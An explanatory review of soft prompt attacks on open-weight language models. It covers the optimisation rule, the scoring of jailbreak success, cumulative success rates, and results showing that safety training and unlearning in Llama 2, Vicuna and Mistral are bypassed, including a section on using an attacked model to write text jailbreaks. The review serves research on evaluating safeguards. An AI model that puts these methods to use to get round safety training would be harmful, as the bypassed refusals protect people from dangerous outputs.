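# Soft prompt attacks on safety training and unlearning in open-weight language models

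## How a language model reads a prompt, and what safety training and unlearning change

A soft prompt attack is a way of getting a language model to produce text that its developers have trained it to withhold. The attacker leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged and adds lists of numbers alongside the ordinary words of the prompt. An optimisation procedure adjusts these lists until the model gives the wanted response. This requires direct access to the model's internals, so the attack applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) applies the attack to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and to unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Both methods change the weights, but it is an open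 question whether they remove the behaviour or knowledge or only make it harder to reach. A successful attack does not settle this by itself, because the optimised input can also carry information.

### From words to vectors

Software called a tokeniser first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt "The capital of France is" would probably become five tokens, one per word, while a rarer word such as "unlearning" may be split into two or three. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often several thousand long. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the model's weights. After the lookup, the model works only with the vectors.

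The layers that follow turn those vectors into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability that token $x_{n+1}$ comes next, given the $n$ tokens so far. After the example prompt, most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Training and gradient-based unlearning mostly consist of changing the weights to raise or lower the probability of chosen text. A soft prompt attack also raises or lowers the probability of chosen text, but it does so by changing the input instead of the weights.

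The 7-billion-parameter model discussed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so a text prompt can put only about 32,000 different vectors in any one position. These vectors sit in a continuous space, and typed text reaches almost none of it. If the space had 4,096 dimensions, for example, allowing just two values per coordinate would already give $2^{4096}$ possible vectors, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The model's layers multiply and add whatever numbers arrive, and nothing checks that a vector came from the table. Somebody who runs the model on their own machine can therefore skip the lookup and feed in any vector, including one halfway between "cat" and "violin".

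An attacker can use gradients to guide the search, because the next-token probabilities are a differentiable function of the input vectors. For each number in the input, the attacker can calculate whether a small increase or a small decrease would make a chosen continuation more likely.

### Soft prompts as a cheap way to adapt a model

Soft prompts began as a way to save resources. In 2021, developers usually adapted a large model to a task by retraining all its weights, which produced a separate full copy of the model for every task. Writing a good text prompt took fewer resources but worked less well. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 71.8 with written prompts, while a fully retrained version of Google's T5 with one sixteenth as many parameters scored 89.3.

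Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the model's weights and put a few trainable vectors, called soft tokens, before the embedded text. If the embedded text is a matrix $X$ of $n$ vectors and the soft prompt is a matrix $P$ of $p$ vectors, the model receives the concatenation $[P; X]$. Training on labelled examples runs as usual, passing the error in the output back through the network, but changes only the numbers in $P$. For the 11-billion-parameter T5, each soft token has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five has 20,480. With this model, prompt tuning with a hundred soft tokens matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, and even a single soft token gave strong results.

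The learned vectors are harder to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens nearest to each vector and found tight clusters, such as *entirely*, *completely*, *totally*, *altogether* and *100%*, but the sequence as a whole did not read as an instruction. They also found the names of the task's answer categories among the neighbours, even when training had started from random vectors, and took this as a sign that the prompt was storing the expected outputs. This is harmless, and perhaps even useful, for adapting a model to a task, but it is a problem for finding out what a model already contains, since training may have put part of the answer into the prompt. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as an extreme case of prompt tuning, in which the attacker trains a separate soft prompt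 for every question.

### Why attacks on chat models first kept to real words

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where a pixel change too small for a person to see can change the label. An attacker can treat pixel values as continuous numbers and follow the gradient directly. Text is harder to attack because swapping one token for another is a discrete jump, and the gradient only roughly predicts its effect. Jailbreaks are prompts that lead a chat model to answer what it would normally refuse. Because of this difficulty, people wrote most of them by hand until Zou and colleagues automated the search with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

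They remark in passing that attacking with soft prompts had proved "relatively trivial". They set the method aside because an optimised vector typically matches no token, so nobody can type it, and public chat services normally accept only text. Schwinn and colleagues give much the same explanation for the field's attention to real tokens. This restriction comes from the interface, so it does not apply to an attacker who has the weights on their own computer.

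Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the weights, gradients and internal vectors. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box attacker, who knows the architecture or which safeguard the developer applied, and classifies soft prompt optimisation as gray-box. Chen and colleagues treat it as white-box, which seems the better fit because computing the gradient requires the weights.

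### Safety training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of web text, including objectionable material. In the most common method of safety training, which follows pretraining, people compare alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation, a later and simpler method, omits the reward model and trains the language model on the compared pairs themselves. When a request is dangerous, the preferred answer is a refusal, so training makes refusals probable. The procedure does not require the model to lose what it learned in pretraining. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and others that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it altogether will always leave the model open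 to adversarial prompts, and they consider their own results consistent with it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning has a more ambitious aim than safety training. Much of the early motivation for it was legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover trained models too, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still debated. Developers have since turned to unlearning to remove copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge as well.

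The data to be unlearned is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Ideally, unlearning yields the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set achieves this and is called exact unlearning, but it is prohibitively expensive for a large model because it discards all the earlier training. Some schemes reduce the expense by splitting the data among several component models, so that a deletion request requires retraining only a few of them, but the developer has to plan for this before training starts. Developers can't simply delete a document from a trained model, because nobody can identify parameters that hold that document and nothing else.

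Approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and adjusts them until the model resembles the retrained one. Much of the research uses *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a harmless test case with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, everything the model knows about them comes from the fine-tuning. Researchers then compare the unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

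The basic method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed simply reversing the sign for the text to be forgotten. With $\theta$ for the weights, $D_F$ for the forget set, $x$ for a question and $y$ for its answer, the method minimises

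$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

the average log-probability of the true answers. Suppose that the question asks where an invented author was born and the answer is Kuwait City. Each step makes "Kuwait City" less likely after that question. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. Taking the probability from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers the objective by 4.5, and taking it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, although by then the model would hardly ever give the answer anyway. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced a common failure to this. The push on an example does not fade once the model has stopped producing it, the weights keep drifting, and the model soon writes gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

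Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to keep the model working. Each update then combines a forgetting gradient and a retaining gradient, and if one is much larger it dominates, whatever the developer intended. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, adapts direct preference optimisation, a safety training method. It keeps only the rejected half, treating the forget-set answer as a dispreferred response with no preferred one to pair it with. The loss depends on the ratio of the probability the model now gives that answer to the probability the original model gave it, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as the ratio does. NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting half of the data. One weakness is that some of the probability taken from an answer moves to paraphrases of it, according to Shankar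 and colleagues.

Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or, like RMU, scramble its internal vectors on the forbidden subject.

### Removal and suppression

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all define their forgetting target by the probability of an answer after a question. A model can meet that target either by losing the fact or by keeping it and no longer producing it after that question, and the loss does not measure which of these happened. Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for taking away the effect of training data on the weights, and "suppression" for keeping content out of the outputs. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, closer to safety training than to deletion.

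An experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) illustrates the distinction. The experimenters asked an unlearned model for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When they also supplied the opening words of the answer, stopping just before the name, the model gave the right name with high accuracy (about 0.9) at every stage of the unlearning. The training had mostly stopped the model from starting the sentence, and a few ordinary words were enough to get round that without any optimisation.

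Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copied internal vectors from an unlearned model into the original model, layer by layer, and measured how well the original could still predict the forgotten answer from them. Their score runs from 0, for knowledge fully intact, to 1, for knowledge erased to the level of a model that never had it. In a comparison of selected settings for each method, gradient difference scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and "I don't know" training 0.251, all below the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. Some of these methods therefore removed a good part of the knowledge rather than merely suppressing it. Another method, which trains the model on plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. These figures come from a single 1-billion-parameter model and TOFU's fictional authors.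 Scores also varied within one model. After one run of "I don't know" training, yes/no questions scored 0.624 and people's names 0.025.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model's outputs can be misleading. Its last stage, which turns internal vectors into words, can become insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still encode.

If a model produces information that was meant to be deleted, that also doesn't show that the deleted records survived. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Or a user may type in a person's age and address, and the model may correctly guess something about that person's health by generalising from similar people.

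### Who holds the weights

How much this matters depends on who is running the model. A misuser can work on consumer hardware, where no provider sees the requests, and wants a correct, usable answer. Whether safety training hid the knowledge or removed it matters to them only because it affects how much effort they need to get that answer. A soft prompt that must already contain the answer is useless to them.

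An auditor working for a developer or a regulator needs to know whether an answer came from the model or from the soft prompt used to extract it. Chen and colleagues describe the task as taking an unlearned model and its forget set and returning a score for whether those records were in the training data. An auditor using soft prompts compares how hard it is to extract the same text from the model before and after unlearning. If the soft prompt itself can supply the text, the auditor may wrongly conclude that unlearning failed.

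A data subject may also want information removed from the model. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. An expert acting for this person would have to show that the data still affect the weights. Extracting a date of birth is weak evidence if a model that was not trained on the article yields the same date under the same attack, and weaker still if the expert used the date as the optimisation target. The law may not require removal. Suppression may suffice in some cases, and a court might give weight to the fact that exposing the information took an unusual, adversarial use of the model.

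## How the attack works and how its success is counted

How much a successful extraction proves depends on the text the attacker optimised towards and the rule for counting a success. The optimisation method is simple. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, October 2023) first presented it as a threat to open-weight chat models, three months after GCG appeared. The paper also says that researchers had mostly ignored such attacks partly because each model has its own embedding space, so vectors optimised on one model do not transfer to another.

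In that first version, the attacker added a perturbation to the prompt's own vectors. Some of the resulting answers broke down into endless repetition. *Soft Prompt Threats*, the 2024 paper by Schwinn and colleagues, leaves those vectors unchanged and appends new ones after them. According to an earlier draft of the paper, this is because changing the prompt's own vectors risks overfitting and worse text.

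### The update rule

The tokeniser and the lookup table turn question number $i$ into a matrix $e^i$, with one row of $D$ numbers for each token. The attacker appends a second matrix, $e_{adv}$, and improves it by repeating the step

$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^{i} \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}),\, y\big)\Big).$$

Here $e_{adv}^{t}$ is the soft prompt after $t$ steps, and $\|$ joins the two matrices end to end. $F$ is the model with its weights frozen, which turns the joined input into a probability for each token of a target text $y$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which for a target of $m$ tokens is

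$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid e^{i} \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t},\, y_{<j}\big),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the target tokens before the $j$-th. The loss is small when the model considers the target likely. The gradient $\nabla$ is taken with respect to the soft prompt and gives one slope for each number in it. The sign function replaces each slope with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The minus sign makes the loss go down. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign, which would make it go up, presumably a misprint.)

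In each step, the attacker runs the model forwards to get the loss, runs it backwards to get the gradients, and moves every number in the soft prompt by the same small amount.

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so every step is the same size however steep the loss is. In the 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without taking the sign, but it needed about ten times as many steps. The 2024 paper compared signed steps with plain gradient descent and with versions that rescaled the gradient or added momentum, and found signed steps the most stable.

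Attacks on images usually limit the size of the change so that people won't notice it. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit, because they wanted to see the model's worst-case behaviour and nobody has to look at the vectors. Larger changes don't always make a better attack, since in their unlearning experiments the soft prompts that had moved furthest tended to produce worse text and fewer right answers.

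### A toy example

Imagine a model that can begin its reply with only two words, "Sorry" or "Sure", and a soft prompt made of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Let the logit of "Sure", meaning the logarithm of the odds in its favour, be

$$z = -4 + a - 2b,$$

so that its probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constants $-4$, $1$ and $-2$ are this model's weights, and they never change. With $a$ and $b$ both at zero, the logit is $-4$ and "Sure" has a probability of about 2%.

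The target is "Sure". Raising $a$ or lowering $b$ reduces the loss, so a signed step of 0.1 raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by 0.1 each. These changes add 0.1 and 0.2 to the logit, so it rises by 0.3 per step. After 10 steps, the probability of "Sure" is 27%. It overtakes "Sorry" at step 14, and after 20 steps, with $a = 2$ and $b = -2$, the logit is 2 and the probability of "Sure" is about 88%. Plain gradient descent with the same step size starts faster but slows down as "Sure" becomes likely, and needs 26 steps to reach that probability.

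Now suppose the attacker may choose only from the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,-2)$ and $(1,2)$, which represent real tokens. The best choice is $(-1,-2)$, which gives "Sure" a probability of 27%. The attacker can't find it by rounding the free solution $(2,-2)$ to the nearest allowed point, because that point is $(1,0)$, which gives "Sure" only 5%.

### Why searching among real tokens is slower

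A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 positions allow 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to test one by one, and a successful attack needs a long series of swaps. GCG, the discrete attack by Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate how much each swap would change the loss, and keeps a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position. It then draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs each candidate through the model to get its true loss, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

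The trial runs are necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of a swap only roughly. In the toy example the logit is a straight-line function, so the gradient would rank the four points correctly, but a real model is far from linear. Zou and colleagues note that the trial runs take up by far the largest part of the computation. Together they change one token, whereas a soft prompt attack changes every number in every vector after one forward and one backward pass. On the five models for which Schwinn and colleagues give times, GCG took more than 1,300 seconds on average and their attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds.

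Schwinn and colleagues ran the fast attack and then rounded the result to real tokens, which anyone could type into a public chatbot. Like others before them, they got no effective attack. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this obstacle the "projection gap", a term from Wen and colleagues, who proposed rounding to real tokens at every step of the optimisation instead of once at the end. Their method did poorly at jailbreaking in the 2026 paper's tests.

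### One question, many questions, many layers

An individual attack optimises a separate soft prompt for each question. A universal attack looks for one soft prompt, $e^{un}_{adv}$, that lowers the average loss over $N$ questions:

$$\min_{e^{un}_{adv}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^{i} \,\|\, e^{un}_{adv}),\, y^{i}\big),$$

where $y^i$ is the target for question $i$. An attacker can append a universal soft prompt to questions that played no part in the optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues usually built theirs on half of a question set and tested it on the other half. A right answer to one of these held-out questions is better evidence about the model, because nobody fitted the soft prompt to that question.

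The multi-layer attack changes how the attacker reads the output. Normally, only the last layer's vector is converted into a word. This attack also converts the vectors of earlier layers, on the theory that an unlearned model's middle layers might still contain a fact that its final layers no longer express. At each position, the software records a next token from every chosen layer but appends only the last layer's token to the text. A model with 32 layers thus yields 32 sequences, one of which is the ordinary answer.

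Schwinn and colleagues broke the results down by layer for only one model. In that model, the last layer gave the most correct answers and the first 16 gave none. Reading all the layers raised the success rate, but some of that rise could come from having more sequences that might contain a correct answer, which is also a problem when an attack is attempted repeatedly.

### Affirmative targets and answer targets

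For GCG, Zou and colleagues chose as the target $y$ an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For a harmless request, this might be "Sure, here is a limerick about rain". Once the model has written those words, a limerick is the most likely continuation. They considered using the whole desired answer as the target but decided against it, because it prescribes one wording where many would do and ties the attack to a single question. Targeting "Sure" alone is riskier, since a suffix could make the model write that word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

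This kind of affirmative target contains none of the answer. For the TOFU questions, which are about invented authors, Schwinn and colleagues always used "Sure, the answer is". For a set of 55 questions about Harry Potter, they had GPT-4 write an opening for each question without giving away the answer, then checked the set by hand.

An answer target contains the answer itself, as in "Sure, the answer is Kuwait City", so the attacker must know it beforehand. The optimisation then trains the soft prompt to make the model produce the words "Kuwait City", and the soft prompt may come to supply them itself. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model had stored the knowledge only if the target did not contain that answer.

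A correct answer doesn't prove that the model retained a fact after unlearning, since a model may infer facts it never saw. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on TOFU without the forget set frequently gave correct answers about the authors in that set, including some answers that were hard to guess.

### Scoring a single response

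Harmful requests have no single right answer. The early draft of the 2024 paper followed Zou and colleagues in searching each response for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist", and counted a response without any of them as a success. The final version uses the judge that came with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The judge is a second language model that is given the request and the response and classifies whether the response does what was asked.

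The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three open-weight models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when scored by keywords and 2.7% when scored by a judge model. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses they inspected only translated the request back into English.

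Judges make mistakes too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s),$$

where $s$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Take two models that an attack really does break half the time. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first, the measured rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% and 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right about 80% of responses in both cases, yet the first model looks clearly less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks which confuse a model with unnatural input get more false acceptances than others, because the garbled or invented responses can fool the judge.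 That worry seems to apply to soft prompts at least as much as to strings of odd tokens.

A judge may also accept a response that is incorrect. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether optimizing the attack for an affirmative opening makes a model hallucinate more.

Unlearning experiments have reference answers, which makes scoring easier. On the Harry Potter questions, a response counts as a success if it contains the right keyword. On TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues use ROUGE-1, which measures the single words a response shares with the reference. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, precision is the same number divided by the length of the response, and the F1 score combines the two. All three range from 0 to 1.

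ROUGE-1 is poorly suited to factual questions because it gives every word the same weight. If the reference answer is "The author was born in Kuwait City", the wrong response "The author was born in Lagos" matches five of the seven words and has a recall of 0.71, while the correct response "Kuwait City" has a recall of 0.29. A higher ROUGE-1 score after an attack may therefore mean that the model has recovered the facts, or only that it has returned to the phrasing of the training data.

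### The cumulative success rate

An attacker who holds the weights can try as often as they like, so Schwinn and colleagues count a question as answered if any attempt gets it right. With $n$ questions, their cumulative success rate is

$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if the correct answer appears at least once among the responses to question $i$, and 0 otherwise. The attempts are usually snapshots of the soft prompt at different points in one optimisation run. For TOFU they use a cumulative version of ROUGE-1, which they describe as the minimum score over the responses. The worst case for an unlearned model would be the maximum, so this is probably a slip in the wording.

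They justify the measure with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle is a good reason to assume an attacker with full access. A more direct reason to count repeated attempts is that deleted medical records are exposed even if it takes an attacker fifteen tries to extract them.

The trouble is that repetition raises the score by itself. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

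$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If one success is enough, a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 33% over 20 independent attempts. The main text of the 2024 paper gives 20 attempts for all experiments, but its appendix describes checking the unlearning runs after each of 100 steps. Over 100 independent attempts, the same 2% chance would become 87%. The real inflation is smaller because soft prompts one step apart are nearly identical and tend to fail together. The judge's errors also add up. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses, over 20 independent responses it will pass about a third of the questions on which every response failed.

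Repeating requests many times can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, which helps explain the high success rate without an attack. In a related experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that more randomness left the average success rate of a single try almost unchanged at about 20%. But it raised many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when there are dozens of tries. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 requests 100 times each at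 an ordinary randomness setting. A judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, where it had found none with single tries.

Soft prompt results should also be compared with repeated sampling without an attack. On the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues' best soft prompt attack reached 30.9%, against 3.6% for a single ordinary try. Drawing 100 random answers per question without a soft prompt, at a tuned level of randomness, reached 27.8%, so most of the apparent gain did not require the attack. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) gave six chat models 20 tries at each harmful request. The average success rate was 81% with the soft prompt attack and 48% with the unaltered requests, which did better than the attack on one model.

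Whoever computes the cumulative rate already knows the correct answers and can pick the right response out of 100. A misuser who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 100 responses is right. An auditor has the forget set to check the responses against, and a single correct one may be enough to justify a closer look.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts, which would distinguish a model that leaks readily from one that leaks once in a hundred tries. For unlearned models, *Leak@k* (2025) similarly draws many responses to each question, estimates how much the most revealing of $k$ responses would give away, and tracks how fast that amount grows with $k$.

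## Chat models trained to refuse: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3

The NeurIPS 2024 version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn and colleagues, reports that the attack succeeded on every harmful request and every model in its main test of safety training. An early draft used different requests and a different scoring method, so its figures are not comparable, but it still shows how much the repeated attempts contributed.

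### The main experiment

Schwinn and colleagues took the requests from the standard part of HarmBench and optimised a separate soft prompt for each one. They checked the response at 20 evenly spaced points during the run and scored the responses with the HarmBench judge.

Three of the models, each with about 7 billion parameters, had no special defences: Meta's Llama 2 chat model, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, and Vicuna, which academic researchers made by fine-tuning Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The cumulative success rate was 100% on all three, and also on two "circuit breaker" models with extra training against attacks, which the next section covers. A separate run on the much larger Llama 3 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, also reached 100%.

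The Mistral result is weak evidence about safety training. The paper lists the model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral AI released without safety training. Even the chat version refuses very little. In 2026, Dubey and colleagues gave it 20 tries at each of 100 unaltered harmful requests, and it complied at least once with 99 of them. The conference paper gives no success rates for unaltered requests, so it doesn't show how much the soft prompt raised the success rate on any of the models.

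Of the four comparison attacks, which use real tokens, only one came close to the soft prompt attack's success rate, and it needs a hand-made template for each model. The four took 3.5 to 37 minutes per request on average. The soft prompt attack's time of just over a second probably doesn't cover the whole run with its 20 checks. Runs against the circuit breaker models had ten times as many steps but took about the same time on average, which suggests that timing stopped at the first success. Individual attacks needed only nine steps on average to get an affirmative opening.

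In the early draft, Schwinn and colleagues also reported success rates without the repeated checks. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 68.5% of requests when only the first response beginning with the affirmative target was judged, and on 100% when success at any check counted. The first-response rates for the other models were higher, between 93% and 98%. Reaching 100% on Llama 2 required a soft prompt of 20 vectors, but a single vector reached 89.4%, counting success at any check.

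According to the appendix of the conference paper, the scored response was the 100 tokens generated after the request, the soft prompt and the target. If this means the experimenters inserted the target themselves, the model started from an agreeing first sentence it had not written, and that sentence may explain some of the attack's success. A hundred tokens is only about 75 words, too short for most complete sets of instructions.

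### Requests the soft prompt had never met

An individual soft prompt might store something specific to its own request, so Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a universal soft prompt on the first half of the HarmBench requests. With this prompt, Llama 2 complied with 91.6% of the second half. Any information in those responses must have come from the model. This is the paper's best evidence that Llama 2's safety training had suppressed a behaviour without removing it.

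Schwinn and colleagues found that universal soft prompts from earlier in an optimisation run did better than the last one in every setting. In the draft's version of the test on unseen requests, Llama 2 had a cumulative success rate of about 99%, but the last soft prompt of each run had a success rate of only 67% to 91%, depending on its length. A likely reason is that, after a certain point, optimisation overfits the vectors to the exact wording of the training targets, which doesn't help with new requests.

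### The comparison with fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights can also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. Schwinn and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using a low-memory method and 100 conversations from an Anthropic dataset in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. After 50 iterations, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the test requests. The universal soft prompt matched this after 9 iterations, reached 91.6% after 20, and needed considerably less memory. Training it required only requests and affirmative openings, with no examples of harmful answers.

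Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the attack needs less computation than fine-tuning and succeeds more often. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the test half had no more than about 100 requests and a gap of 2.8 percentage points is therefore only two or three of them. The first claim is also uncertain, since an iteration may not take the same amount of work in both methods. The draft gives the same 88.8% for fine-tuning as the final version, although the draft used AdvBench requests, keyword scoring and a different split of the data. The attack's figures did change between the two versions (in the draft it needed 30 iterations to match fine-tuning). The identical fine-tuning figure may be a coincidence, but if they carried it over from the draft, the final version compares results from two different tests.

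They tried only one short fine-tuning run on one model, so the comparison can't show what a more determined attacker would achieve by fine-tuning. A later section covers a 2026 study of twenty-one models that ranks the two methods again. In practice, a fine-tuned model answers ordinary typed requests in any software, whereas a soft prompt works only in software that accepts vectors as input.

### What the responses were like

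A model might stop refusing and produce nonsense, so Schwinn and colleagues also measured the quality of the text. Perplexity is a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a response of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j \mid y_{<j})\Big),$$

so a text to which the model gives a probability of one half at every token has a perplexity of 2. Fluent prose scores lower than random words. All the attacked models produced responses with lower perplexity than the unattacked ones, Mistral most clearly. (Many of the published values are below 1, which is impossible under this definition, so they are probably the logarithm.) Low perplexity rules out word salad, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since a response that repeats one phrase over and over is also very predictable.

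They measured toxicity with toxic-bert, a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. The attack raised the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral by more than chance would explain, but not Vicuna's ($p = 0.73$). Attacked Llama 2 also scored higher than fine-tuned Llama 2. But the classifier looks for offensive language and, according to the draft, often missed subtler toxicity. It could score a string of insults near 1 and polite, accurate instructions for something dangerous near 0. The attack had a 100% success rate on Vicuna with no detectable rise in toxicity, which suggests that success rate and toxicity score capture different things, or that Vicuna often complied without an attack.

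Neither measure tests whether the answers were correct, and Schwinn and colleagues did not check. One of the three sample responses in their appendix gives advice on a different crime from the one in the request, so it fails to give a misuser what they asked for.

A stricter test two years later found much lower success rates. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran the soft prompt attack again on Vicuna, Llama 2 and two newer small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They scored one final response per request instead of 20, and counted the attack as successful only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both rated that response harmful. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 49% of requests for Llama 2, 46% for Vicuna and 18% for each of the newer models. On a set of 320 HarmBench requests, the rates ranged from 17% to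 39%.

Keyword scoring found no refusal phrase in 83% of the same Llama 3.2 responses, so the 18% is not clear evidence of progress in safety training. The soft prompt had mostly stopped the model from refusing explicitly, but usually without getting it to provide what was requested. Across all their tests of the soft prompt attack, Li and colleagues found that a third of the responses contained no refusal phrase but still seemed safe to both judges. Some responses of this kind, from the various attacks they compared, repeated a few characters for hundreds of tokens, turned the request into a film script, or refused in Chinese. Another answered a request for instructions to build a weapon with a list of baking ingredients.

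Keyword scoring also counts some harmful responses as refusals, often because they warn that the activity is illegal. This happened with 15% of the soft prompt responses, all of which both judges found to contain harmful content. The same error probably explains why, in the 2024 draft, Schwinn and colleagues list twelve requests on which most of their attacks failed against Mistral. Eleven of those requests contain the word "illegal". The affirmative target repeats the request, so if "illegal" was on the keyword list, a fully compliant response would have counted as a refusal.

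### From vectors to text

Schwinn and colleagues found an indirect way to use a soft prompt to produce text jailbreaks, since rounding the soft prompt to real tokens fails. They optimised a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 on half of the HarmBench requests, then asked the attacked model to write 200 jailbreaks for each request in the other half. These jailbreaks had a success rate of 43.6%. Without the soft prompt, Llama 2 generally declined to write any, so the success rate was 0%.

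Schwinn and colleagues don't name the model on which they tested the jailbreaks, or say whether one success out of 200 was enough, as it would be under their cumulative measure. The 0% reflects Llama 2's refusal to write jailbreaks and doesn't measure how well it can write them. A comparison with jailbreaks written by an equally capable model that had never learned to refuse would be more informative. The soft prompt removed a refusal but was never itself turned into text. The model then carried out a writing task that others could have given to a model without safety training.

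### From one model to another

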